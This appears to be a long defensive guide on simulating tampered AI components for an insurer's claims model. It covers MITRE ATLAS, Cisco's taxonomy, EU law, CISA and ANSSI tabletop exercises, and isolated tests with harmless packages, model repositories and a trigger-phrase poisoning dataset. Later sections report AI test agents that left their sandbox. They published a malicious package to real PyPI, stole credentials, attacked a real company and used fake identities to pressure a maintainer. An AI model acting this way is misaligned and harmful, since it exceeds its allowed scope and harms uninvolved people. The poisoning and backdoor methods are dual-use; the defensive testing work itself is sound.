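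The later alteration gives the attacker persistence, which means keeping access despite restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. MITRE notes that attackers often achieve this by leaving behind poisoned training data or manipulated models. An exercise about stolen gateway keys could therefore continue after the participants replace the keys. The facilitator could reveal that the attacker had also used the keys to change the approved claims model, and ask how anyone would find out.

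ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown it to work, and "realized" means that somebody has observed it in a real attack. "Demonstrated" is another level. insidejob's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, a copy of the catalogue, grades the overall technique "realized". This doesn't show that criminals have used backdoored weights, because the same entry covers software and data. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, another copy, gives the same grade to publishing a malicious agent tool, which is consistent with the malicious skills found on ClawHub.

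### From the catalogue to a working exercise

ATLAS is less useful for running these scenarios than for describing them. Threat emulation exercises copy the known methods of real attackers. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), a research partnership with companies, named emulation through structured playbooks as one aim of its Secure AI project.

In May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project had produced guidance, playbook structures and some initial scenarios. The scenarios they name use prompt injection against company chatbots, with scripts that let testers choose the model. They mention no scenario with a tampered dataset, model, package or tool.

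The project team also planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating simulated attacks. This would build on two plug-ins that MITRE and its partners released in early 2023 to add ATLAS techniques to Caldera. For now, a team that wants to simulate a tampered component can take its steps from ATLAS but should expect to build much of the exercise itself.

Investigations of real systems can help defenders design a simulation. In February, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on the personal agent OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and identified chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on. Chokepoints are good places to test because a control that works there may stop several attacks.

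The ATLAS case studies are another source. Trend Micro contributed one that describes how a supply-chain compromise could poison a company's model development pipeline and matches each stage of the attack to a technique. It concerns cloud servers and containers, so it would suit the insurer's build server better than its public dataset.

### Cisco's taxonomy as a checklist

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* lists ways to tamper with a component in more detail. Its full taxonomy has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. A separate supply chain list has 22 types of threat, seven of them about model files and their formats. The others cover manipulated models, compromised distribution, and what happens when the component runs. Some threats are easy to overlook in a scenario, such as forcing a user back to an older, weaker version of a package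 or tampering with the logs that investigators would need.

For each supply-chain threat, the list gives the relevant file types, warning signs and a suggested defence, which helps defenders decide what to look for. Cisco also suggests comparing possible techniques with existing controls and testing those the company is least prepared to handle. This could change the insurer's priorities. If it had already pinned every package but never examined its training data, it would learn more from the scenario about the letters.

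Cisco's comparison with other catalogues is less useful. Cisco gives its own framework full marks in all seven categories and rates ATLAS as not covering multiple agents and tools. But ATLAS added techniques for AI agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco published the comparison. The two catalogues work well together because ATLAS provides the sequence of an attack and Cisco's framework provides the variations at each step.

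### What European law requires

No provision of the EU AI Act or DORA discussed here explicitly requires a company to simulate a tampered component, but doing so could help it meet duties under both laws.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The article does not specify which methods to use. A threat simulation could provide evidence that the detection and response measures work, though it would not prove compliance on its own.

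These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The insurer may not have to comply even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't obviously include recommendations on repair claims.

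Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to carry out adversarial testing and protect their models against cyberattacks. An insurer that only uses such a model does not have these duties under Article 55. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, so companies should not expect a detailed test plan from either.

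DORA is more specific about testing and has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers insurance companies, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. All but the smallest of these must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Suitable methods under DORA include analyses of open-source software, scenario-based tests and penetration tests. A modest exercise with a tampered package could therefore be part of the insurer's yearly testing if the claims assistant supports a critical or important function.

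Only firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, the secret red-team test on live systems, at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. The Commission's detailed rules came into force on 8 July 2025. For insurers, the size thresholds include gross premiums above €1.5 billion and technical provisions, the money held for future claims, above €10 billion. An insurer must also pass at least one higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums. Authorities can exempt a firm above the thresholds, or select one below them because of its importance and risk.

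If the insurer were selected, the minimum of 12 weeks for active testing might be too short for a scenario with a poisoned dataset. The insurer retrains its model only once a quarter, so all 12 weeks could pass without a training run. The testers would have to schedule the scenario around the next run or ask the control team for a leg-up, such as an extra training run on an isolated copy of the system.

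## Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise doesn't require training a model, because the facilitator can just announce that the insurer's model was trained on poisoned letters. The participants then decide what to do about it. Facilitators usually release the news in a series of short messages, called injects, so that people have to act before they know the whole story. The US and French governments have both run tabletop exercises in which someone tampers with an AI component.

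### The CISA exercise of June 2024

In a press release, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry, held at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. The exercise was the first federal one with private companies on responding to AI security incidents. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) gives the date as 13 June 2024.

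The scenario included two tampered open-source components. One was a poisoned dataset used to fine-tune a spam filter. The other was a fake update to an open-source model, which ran code when somebody loaded it.

An attack that poisons a spam filter is hard to recognise because every filter lets some bad email through. A security team that sees a few more malicious messages than usual will probably block the senders. Once the team learns that the training data was poisoned, blocking senders is no longer enough, because the attacker may know exactly which messages will pass. The team then has to choose between keeping a filter it can't trust and turning it off, which would let in ordinary spam too. It also has to recheck the email that the filter has already accepted.

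The team has to respond faster to the fake update, because any machine that loaded it may be under the attacker's control. The team has to disconnect those machines and replace their keys before it knows what the attacker wanted.

Using both components in one scenario lets the facilitator test whether participants stop investigating too early. Participants who have found and removed the malicious code may believe the incident is over, although the filter still has the behavior it learned from the poisoned data. A facilitator who withholds the cause of the filter's errors until then can see whether anyone asks about its training data without a hint.

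### The playbook and Joseph Lucas's criticism

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for this exercise and a second one. Three of the objectives mention information sharing. CISA used the lessons from this exercise to draft a playbook on how government and companies should work together during AI security incidents. It tested the draft in the second exercise, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and published the playbook in January 2025. The playbook includes the 2022 attack on PyTorch as a case study.

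In *Thoughts*, Joseph Lucas, who works in AI security and was an early supporter of CISA's partnership, considered the first exercise valuable and well run, and wanted more like it. But he argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. A group like CISA's can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. If a company keeps quiet because it thinks sharing is riskier than it is worth, another channel for sharing won't help. Lucas suggested finding out what specific information each organisation lacks.

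He also doubted that an AI security incident differs much from any other. He is largely right about the fake model update, since the response is much the same as for a malicious package. His view fits the poisoned filter less well. After an ordinary break-in, a company can often reinstall the affected software from its original source, but if it rebuilds the filter from the same dataset, it gets the same bad filter. The usual procedures still apply, but the company also has to make a few extra decisions about data and older models.

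### The French exercise of February 2025

*AI & Cyber* (2025), by the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes an exercise the agency held on 11 February 2025 during the AI Action Summit in Paris. It involved 200 professionals from more than 70 companies and other organisations, and another 50 people facilitated or observed. Each room brought together AI specialists, security specialists and crisis managers. Two facilitators led each group, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security.

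The scenario had two attackers and one AI supplier. The supplier offered an open-source model for office work (summarising emails and searching documents) and proprietary models for specialised tasks. The timeline in ANSSI's briefing for facilitators marks 2:30, 4:00 and 5:00 pm, which are probably when the first part starts, the second part starts and the exercise ends. The last column of the table lists the main decisions that the affected organisations face at each stage.

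| Stage | What happens | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise, hidden from the players | A state-backed attacker breaks into the supplier and poisons the training data of a video-surveillance model | Nothing yet, because nobody knows |
| First part | Researchers publish a vulnerability in the office assistant. Criminals use it to extract confidential documents from several companies, including an invented financial firm | Whether to keep using the assistant, and how to find out which documents it could read |
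| Second part | The stolen data appears online. At an invented airport, a symbol in the camera images activates the backdoor, and the false alarm leads to an evacuation | Whether to trust the alarm, whether this is an attack or a malfunction, and how to run the airport without the system |

The hidden stage makes the second part difficult. The airport's trouble comes from a different attacker, who got in earlier and did something else. Players who have just spent an hour or more on a leak from the same supplier may assume that both problems have the same cause, but fixing the assistant would leave the surveillance model unchanged.

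The airport's proprietary model was the only tampered component in this scenario. The open-source office assistant had a vulnerability, which the briefing doesn't describe as planted. A company that buys from a commercial supplier can still receive a poisoned model with a valid signature.

The customers also found out in different ways. Once researchers had published the vulnerability, any company could check whether it used the assistant, but the airport's first sign of trouble was the system's behaviour.

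The airport also has to rely on its supplier for evidence, because the supplier holds the training data and the earlier versions of the model. The insurer, by contrast, can read every one of its public letters and see who contributed it, but no supplier has a contractual duty to investigate or answer the phone. An exercise for the insurer should therefore make its own staff investigate.

### What the French participants recommended

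ANSSI collected the participants' advice but did not score their decisions. It also states that the recommendations do not bind the participants or the organisers. The report therefore records what experienced people thought a company should do, but does not show whether any group handled the airport scenario well.

The participants seem to have disagreed, or changed their minds, on the question Lucas raised. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* begins its answer on crisis management by calling for a significant overhaul of existing plans instead of a simple adaptation, but concludes that companies don't need to rethink their plans completely, only to make sure they cover AI. The second view is more convincing, because most of the measures the participants suggested, such as isolating systems and assigning clear roles, already belong in any good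 incident plan.

An AI model is harder to patch than ordinary software because customers may have fine-tuned it, and an update can disrupt their changes. The participants therefore discussed adding stricter safeguards around the model, replacing it temporarily, or distributing small corrections to its weights. They also noted that it is hard to warn others about a hidden trigger, or remove it, without knowing exactly what it is.

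Companies can examine the open-source code around a model to find vulnerabilities, but they can't do the same with its weights. One recommendation in ANSSI's report is therefore too optimistic in saying that the transparency of open-source code lets companies examine how a model works inside and find vulnerabilities.

Many of the 11 discussion questions were very broad. One was how organisations can balance the use of AI in security tools against the risks of bias, dependence on automation and loss of privacy. Such questions helped people from different fields compare their views, which was one of ANSSI's aims. A company testing its own response needs narrower questions, such as who can switch off the claims assistant this morning.

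### A scenario for the insurer

Planners can use existing exercise materials. ANSSI has published its exercise kit in English, with the scenario, the questions and guides for players and facilitators. CISA (2024) also offers a tabletop package on open-source software, with spaces for an organisation's name and date.

ANSSI's general template for cyber exercises (2021) is useful for writing the messages. It gives each message a time, a sender, a recipient, a means of delivery and an expected reaction. The expected reaction is easy to leave out, but it is necessary according to ANSSI's *Organiser un exercice de gestion de crise cyber* (2020). It has to match the aims of the exercise, and it helps the facilitators adapt the scenario if the players do something very different.

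This scenario uses the poisoned letters. The insurer retrains its model every January, April, July and October. The scenario begins on a Monday in early October, before that month's retraining. The assistant handles 400 claims each working day and pays those under €1,000 without review. Without the assistant, the adjusters can handle 250 claims a day.

Only the facilitator knows the full story. Somebody used one contributor account to add 120 letters to the April edition of the public dataset and 80 more to the July edition. In all of them, the insurer fully pays a claim that names a particular garage. Both the April and July models therefore have the backdoor.

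| Time | Message | Question | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | A finance analyst reports that the assistant has recommended full payment on 45 of 48 claims naming one garage since April. An adjuster has looked at 12 of the 45 and would have refused 9 | Does the assistant keep running? | Head of claims |
| Monday, 11:00 | A data scientist sees a notice on the model hub. The dataset's maintainers have removed 80 suspicious letters from the July edition | Can the insurer go back to the April model? | Head of the data team |
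| Monday, 15:00 | The data team finds that the same account added 120 letters in April | Which past recommendations does the insurer recheck? | Head of claims, with the finance department |
| Thursday, 9:00 | The claims desk has 450 claims waiting and 150 more each day. It asks for a retrained model by Monday | Does the insurer retrain now, and on what? | Head of the data team, with approval from the head of security |
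| Thursday, 11:00 | Another insurer asks if the dataset is safe. The garage's lawyer asks why payments have stopped | Whom does the insurer warn, and what does it tell them? | Head of legal affairs |

The exercise takes about two and a half hours, with 30 minutes for each message. One named person has to answer each question, even if others advise, because a group can easily discuss a problem for half an hour without deciding anything.

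The facilitator also withholds some facts until somebody asks for them. The most useful are the results of testing the saved models on 20 claims that they should refuse. With the garage's name added, the January model approves 1 claim, the April model 17 and the July model 18. Without the name, each model approves 1.

### Whether to switch the assistant off

At 9:00, the head of claims can't know whether the model has a backdoor or has learned a harmless-looking shortcut from untampered data. ANSSI's participants emphasised the difference between an attack and a malfunction, and investigators will eventually need to establish which one happened. In both cases, a good first decision is to stop automatic payments immediately and have an adjuster decide every claim.

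Sending only this garage's claims to an adjuster would be less disruptive than switching the assistant off, but it assumes that the garage's name is the only trigger. That is a reasonable risk for an hour or two while the team investigates. Once the notice about the dataset arrives at 11:00, the insurer should switch the assistant off, because the team no longer knows what else the model has learned. This leaves 150 claims a day unprocessed, so the backlog reaches 450 by Thursday morning. If the players keep the assistant running, the facilitator can replace the backlog with a new batch of bad payments.

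ANSSI's participants advised disconnecting a compromised system from the internet but leaving it on to preserve evidence. Leaving it on matters most when malicious code may be running in memory. For the claims model, the important evidence is on disk, so a good answer also includes copying the current weights, training data and recommendation log before anyone changes them.

### Whether an older model is clean

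The main trap in the scenario is that the April model seems like the obvious replacement, because the maintainers' notice mentions only the July edition. The notice describes only what the maintainers have found so far, and the attacker may have done more.

In a good answer, the team checks when the suspicious account first contributed and then tests the saved models with the garage's name. Both checks suggest that the January model is clean, but they don't prove it, because the attacker might have used another account earlier or chosen a second trigger. The team should also check its saved copy of the model against the recorded hash.

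ANSSI's participants called this kind of step back a "controlled downgrade". Its drawback is that the older model may be out of date. If the insurer changed its policy wording in June, the January model would not have been trained on the new terms, so adjusters would have to handle claims under them without its help.

The 11:00 message also tests communication within the insurer. It goes to a data scientist, who may treat it as a data-quality problem and just download the corrected edition. ANSSI's participants complained that security alerts are often hard for data scientists to use. In this exercise, the security team depends on a data scientist to recognise a notice about letters as a security alert.

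### Which recommendations to recheck

The insurer has made about 54,000 recommendations since April (400 a day for 27 weeks). It should begin with the 48 that name the garage, especially any it paid automatically, since nobody has looked at those. It can then search the 200 planted letters for other unusual names and phrases and check past claims that contain them. It should also check refusals, because the letters could have trained the model to reject a particular person's claims.

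Rechecking a random sample of the remaining claims is useful but can't rule out another backdoor. If the insurer rechecks 300 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), or 540 of 54,000 claims. Those could easily include claims that contain a rare trigger. The head of claims should say how many claims the insurer will recheck, why it will stop there, and what would make it continue.

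### Whether to retrain

The backlog makes fast retraining attractive, and removing the planted letters takes only minutes. But if the data team continues training from the July model, clean letters are unlikely to remove the backdoor. The team should start again from the base model, or from the January model if it trusts that one.

A less obvious problem is that the insurer also trains on its own closed claims, which now include claims that the assistant wrongly paid to the garage. If these stay in the training data, the new model may learn the same pattern from them, even without any planted letters. A good answer is to recheck the closed claims and remove or correct the wrongly paid ones before retraining.

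The team also has to decide whether to use the public dataset at all. Removing one account's letters is enough only if the attacker had one account. Leaving out the whole dataset is safer until the maintainers can explain how they came to accept 200 planted letters, though the model may write worse replies without it.

The insurer would therefore be unwise to promise a retrained model by Monday. It could reduce the backlog sooner by using the January model for claims under the old policy wording. An adjuster would approve every recommendation, and a separate rule would flag the garage's name. ANSSI's participants discussed safeguards of this kind around a model, but the rule works only for triggers the insurer already knows about.

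### Whom to warn

Lucas's criticism is useful here because "share information with partners" is too vague an answer when each recipient needs different information. The maintainers have removed only the July letters, so they urgently need to know about the 120 from April, which are still in the dataset. The other insurer needs the account's name and the affected editions to check its own models. Neither needs customer data or the amounts the insurer lost.

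The insurer needs to tell customers if a recheck changes the decision on their claim. The legal team has to find out which authorities it must notify and by when. ANSSI's participants mentioned data-protection and cybersecurity authorities as examples, though the poisoned letters alone don't mean that anyone has stolen personal data.

The garage is the delicate case because the letters mention it, but that doesn't prove the owner wrote them. A good reply tells the lawyer, without making an accusation, that the insurer is reviewing certain payments and when it expects to finish.

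### What the discussion cannot show

The first message describes the suspicious pattern to the participants, so the exercise doesn't test whether a finance analyst would have noticed it. The facilitator can at least ask which regular report would show approval rates by garage. If nobody can name one, the insurer has found a likely gap in its monitoring within the first ten minutes.

Participants may also give answers that sound good but are false. The head of the data team might say that the January model is in storage and could be running within an hour, when somebody deleted it in August to save space. Participants may also be wrong about the contributor records, or about how easy it is to separate wrongly paid cases from the rest. The facilitator can check some of these answers during the exercise, for example by asking someone to open the list of saved models.

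Other answers take longer to verify. Campus Cyber's *Conduire un retour d’expérience d’un exercice de gestion de crise d’origine Cyber* (2026), a French guide to learning from such exercises, recommends one debriefing immediately afterwards and another later. Between the two, the data team could try to load the January model on a spare server and time the attempt.

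## Technical exercises with harmless test components

Loading the January model on a spare server is already a small technical exercise, because the data team measures something it had previously only claimed. Similarly, to simulate an attack with a tampered component, testers let a harmless test component reach the insurer's systems by the usual route and watch what happens. The hardest requirement is keeping the component away from everyone who hasn't agreed to take part.

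### How professionals have tested this route

MITRE ATLAS includes a case known as organization confusion, in which a security researcher targeted a company whose staff used Hugging Face. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, the researcher opened an unverified organisation account (a shared account for a group of users) in the company's name. Employees found the account, took it for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and replace these models. The researcher then added remote-control software to one and uploaded it again, so that anyone who loaded the model would run the software.

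Company rules about model hubs usually cover downloads, but this attack began with an upload, so the insurer's list of approved accounts should also cover where staff may put models. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) draws on experience of using malicious models in red-team work and bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. According to the post, such attacks are practical mainly because of confusion over organisation accounts, since a random malicious file in a huge collection will probably never run on anyone's computer.

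The ATLAS record mixes what the researcher did with what an attacker could have done. The researcher looked for keys and other secrets, but the record describes stolen credentials only as something that "could be" sent out. It also includes a demonstration of planting false facts in a public Llama model rather than one of the company's own. The case is good evidence that employees will trust a plausible account, but weaker evidence of how much damage would follow.

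IBM's attack-testing team, X-Force Red, has concentrated on the systems where companies train and store their own models. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven scenarios the team has carried out for clients. All rely on valid credentials, which attackers might get through phishing or find in shared folders and public code repositories. In two scenarios, the testers replaced a model in the client's own registry with one that ran code when the client deployed it. In another, they changed a file in the client's code repository, and the training system ran the changed version.

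One of the replacements needed only read access to the model service and write access to the storage holding the model files. A company that secures its registry but not the storage behind it is therefore still exposed. Hawkins recommends restricting access to that storage, checking models for changes, and searching the logs for accounts that list, download and replace models within a day. He also advises testers to try replacement models outside production. The article shows that these attacks work, but it gives no success rates or number of clients.

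### Why public registries are out of bounds

The researcher in the Hugging Face case used the public hub, where testers can't control who else finds their component. PoisonGPT, the demonstration with a lookalike name, had the same problem. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, people unaware of the exercise could have downloaded the model and built it into their applications. Hugging Face disabled the repository only after the researchers disclosed what they had done. Public packages can also spread widely. In another ATLAS case copied by PromptRiskDB, researchers tracked more than 30,000 downloads of huggingface-cli, a package whose name language models had made up.

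An AI model has also published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a capture-the-flag challenge that the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5. In this type of challenge, the player has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. The model found an invented company's setup instructions, which told employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI.

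The instructions had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package. Anthropic found the incident only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

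In late July, test agents that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge. Agents took a total of 19 such actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had wrongly connected the project with its target because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test environment's network records. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the change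 contained malware. The agent then argued with him from two of its accounts. He began to doubt his conclusion, but confirmed it by running the code in isolation. The maintainer rejected the change.

Even a harmless test package on PyPI would run on the computers of people who had not agreed to the test, and the insurer has no right to give permission on their behalf. The testers might also mistake a security company's scanner for one of the insurer's own machines, which would spoil the results. Submitting test letters to the public dataset would also involve people who had not agreed to the test, because volunteers would have to review the letters and other companies might train on them.

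Because the exercise stays off public sites, the insurer can't directly test whether an employee would choose a lookalike account on the real hub. It can partly make up for this by searching its download records for accounts that aren't on the approved list.

### Written authority and a sealed-off replica

Before anyone builds a test component, the people responsible for the affected systems must approve the exercise in writing. For the claims assistant, these are the owners of the gateway, the model and the training data. The insurer may also need its cloud provider's permission. The written approval lists the testers, the dates, the machines and accounts they may use, and the people who can stop the exercise.

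The insurer's document should list permitted actions as well as machines, and forbid everything else. In particular, the testers may not publish anything on a public site, contact outsiders, use real customer data or cause a real payment. This is because a list of machines can leave gaps. According to OpenAI, the instructions in the AISI test named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

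The control team also keeps a private record of the component's name and hash. If a defender finds the component and is about to report it to PyPI or the police, the team can quickly confirm that it belongs to the exercise.

The testers then set up a private mirror, an internal server that holds copies of packages, models and datasets from public sites. They connect it to a replica of the insurer's build and model servers that contains invented claims and fake keys. The replica needs the same build files, approval steps and logging as the real system, because even tidying up a build file may remove the weakness the testers are looking for.

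Firewalls should keep the replica off the internet, and the testers should check this by trying to connect from every machine. Anthropic lists a careful check of all internet paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Many mirrors automatically fetch a missing package from the public registry, so an apparently isolated server could install a stranger's package through the mirror. The testers should turn this feature off.

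Invented names can also match real ones. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. The model couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The insurer can avoid this by using web addresses that end in ".test", which is reserved for testing.

### What the test component may do

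The component's only effect is to leave a mark. For a package or model repository, the mark is a line of text with the exercise's name, the component's version, the machine and the time. The component doesn't read passwords or customer data, sends nothing outside the replica, and stops writing marks after a fixed date. A second person reads all its code, and the testers record its hash before using it.

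The component contains nothing harmful, so a clean result from a malware scanner is not a failure. The exercise is useful for testing controls that check where a component came from or whether it has changed, such as pinned hashes, approved accounts and human review.

These exercises are more informative when the controls fail than when they succeed. Controls that let in an undisguised test component would probably let in a malicious one too, but a determined attacker might still get past controls that block it.

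### Entry, observation and stopping

The test component has to arrive in the usual way, through a scheduled build, a request for a new model or the quarterly dataset download. If a tester asks an administrator to copy it onto a server, the exercise doesn't test the intake checks.

The testers keep their own record of when the component became available, which machines fetched it, when it ran and when somebody reacted. Afterwards, they compare this record with the defenders' logs. The insurer needs better logging if an installation is missing from the logs, but more logging won't help if the installation was logged and nobody responded.

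The control team should agree in advance on when to stop the exercise. The exercise should stop if a mark appears on a machine outside the agreed list, the replica connects to the internet, a production system slows down or a real incident begins. It should also stop if staff are about to warn customers or authorities about an attack that isn't real.

At least two people should be able to stop the exercise without asking anyone, and they should practise doing so before it starts. SANS, a security training organisation, describes similar advice for companies that run AI agents, which is to have named human owners and the authority to shut agents down without further approval.

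The stop conditions also need constant monitoring. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected traffic through the anonymity network Tor. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of the alert. It has since started adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test.

### Removal and proof of removal

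Deleting the component from the mirror doesn't remove copies that may remain in download caches, container images, backups and employees' laptops. Before the exercise, the testers should therefore save a list of the files and hashes on every machine in scope. Afterwards, they rebuild the affected servers from clean images and compare the new files with the list. SANS also favours rebuilding from known-good images after an attack by AI agents, because investigators may be unable to reliably reconstruct what the agents did.

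The testers then search all the agreed systems for the component's hash and the exercise's name, and run the normal build again. No new marks should appear in the log. A broken log would also show none, so the testers send it one known line to confirm that it still works. They should keep watching through at least one more scheduled build, in case an old copy returns from a cache.

Forgotten material can affect later tests as well as real systems. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

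### A package that records its own installation

This exercise tests whether the insurer's build server keeps to its pinned versions. Suppose the gateway needs a small text-formatting package, now at version 2.4.0. The testers put a new release in the private mirror. It formats text exactly as before but also writes one line when pip installs it. They then wait for the replica's next scheduled build.

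If the pin works, the server installs 2.4.0 again and no line appears in the testers' log. If the pin is missing, the mirror's records show that the server fetched the new release, and the line appears in the log. The new version should also appear in the insurer's bill of materials. If it doesn't, the insurer would struggle to find the package during a real incident.

As a baseline, the testers run the same build a day earlier with the mirror unchanged and save the installed versions, hashes and log entries. They then examine only the differences between the two builds. They also deliberately install the new release on a spare machine to check that the recording code works, because a fault in it could explain a missing log entry.

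If the pin works, the testers can't tell whether the insurer's three-day wait for new releases works too. To test the wait, they need another build in which an engineer requests the latest version. The build system should refuse the new release until three days have passed.

If the project's latest release is 2.4.0, testers can number their own release 2.4.0.1, as long as the project doesn't use four-part numbers. A number like 2.4.1 may clash with the project's next release. If the testers use 99.0, any machine that keeps the test release will treat later genuine releases as older and may never install them, including security fixes.

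To clean up, the testers delete the release from the mirror, empty the download caches and rebuild the container images. They then confirm that every machine in scope has version 2.4.0 with its original hash.

### A model repository that writes one log line

The testers copy a small open-weight model into the mirror and add a Python file that the altered copy needs in order to load. The file writes one line and then loads the model normally. The exercise tests whether the insurer accepts models only from approved accounts, compares hashes, and blocks code from repositories.

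If the testers offered only an altered copy under a lookalike account and the insurer refused it, it would be hard to tell whether the alteration or the account was the reason. They therefore offer three versions separately.

| Version | Account in the mirror | Files | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Approved | Unchanged | The model loads and no line appears |
| Plain copy | Lookalike | Unchanged | The insurer refuses it because of the account |
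| Altered copy | Approved | Python file added and configuration changed | The insurer refuses it because the hashes differ |

The original is the untampered control. If it fails to load, the problem is in the replica and the other results mean little. The altered copy simulates an attack through a publisher's stolen account, in which the component keeps its correct name and only its files change.

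If the insurer accepts the altered copy, the loading program's settings are the next defence. With repository code turned off, the program should report an error and write no line to the log. The testers should keep watching the log, because an engineer with a deadline may turn the setting on to clear the error. A line that appears an hour later would show that the control works only if engineers leave the setting off.

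Testers can also use the same replica to check for the weakness Hawkins found in storage permissions. Using an ordinary data scientist's account, they try to replace the approved model with the altered copy, first through the registry and then directly in the storage behind it. Both attempts should fail and appear in the logs.

During clean-up, the testers delete the copies from the mirror, the registry and the loading program's cache. They also restore any settings that staff changed during the exercise, which is easy to forget. Finally, they load the original again, compare its hashes with the recorded ones and confirm that no line appears.

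### Training data that teaches a harmless phrase

To test the dataset route, the testers write 200 claims letters that mention an invented street, Quillfeather Lane. They pair each letter with a reply that gives a correct recommendation and ends with the sentence "The blue umbrella is in the hall." They add these examples to a private copy of the newest dataset edition under an invented contributor's name, then pass the copy to the data team for the usual review.

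A good reviewer would notice that a new contributor had added 200 letters, or that the same strange sentence appeared in all of them. The sentence is deliberately easy to spot, so a team that misses it needs a better review process. Finding it doesn't mean the team would catch a dataset like the ones in *Phantom Transfer*, where no single example looked suspicious.

Whatever the review finds, the testers then train a throwaway copy of the model, which never handles real claims, on the altered edition. For comparison, they train another copy with the same settings on the same edition without the 200 letters. Both models answer 100 new letters that mention Quillfeather Lane and 100 that don't. The altered model should write the phrase in most replies to letters that mention the street and almost never in the others, while the clean model should never write it. If the altered model rarely writes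 it, the training hasn't worked and the testers need to add more letters before continuing.

The testers can learn more by giving the data team one strange reply and asking where the sentence came from than by running an ordinary accuracy test, because no old claim mentions the street. The team has to find the letters, the contributor and every saved model trained on that edition. The testers already know the answer, so they can check what the head of the data team said in the tabletop exercise about contributor records.

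The result gives little information about the chance of a real attack. Teaching a model a fixed sentence is easy, but a backdoor that changes payment decisions might need more examples or be less reliable.

After the exercise, the testers delete the altered dataset, both throwaway models, and any model versions saved during training. They also have to delete the replies, because the insurer trains on its own closed claims, and a stray reply about the umbrella could end up in next quarter's training data. To check that nothing remains, they search the data and model stores for the phrase and compare the list of saved models with the one from before the exercise. They can also give the production model a few invented letters from Quillfeather Lane to check that nobody mixed up the files.

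### When to start with the component already inside

Installing the component for the testers makes sense when the insurer wants to test detection or recovery, or when the normal route would take too long. It is also the sensible next step after the intake checks have stopped the component, because no check catches every tampered component.

For example, the control team could install the test package on 3 of the replica's 20 servers and then send staff a mock public warning about it. The staff have to find all the affected servers and replace the fake keys. The control team knows there are three, so it can tell if the staff stop searching too early. For weights, the control team could put an altered adapter in the approved registry and see whether the next routine hash check finds it.

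Testers need to state the starting point, because it changes what the result means. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes an AISI test from December 2026 in which a setup error gave AI models more access to a simulated company network than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise", so the results don't show how hard it is to get in from outside. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately.

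The simulated company also had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The insurer's exercise would have the same gap if none of its analysts monitored the replica containing the test component, and the insurer could not then conclude that its defenders had missed the component.

### Using an AI agent as the tester

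The insurer may want an AI agent to run the exercise, since an agent can work overnight and try many routes. AISI published a warning about using agents this way on 28 September 2026, after simulating supply-chain attacks with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The simulated internet included open-source projects and developers outside the scope of the agent's task.

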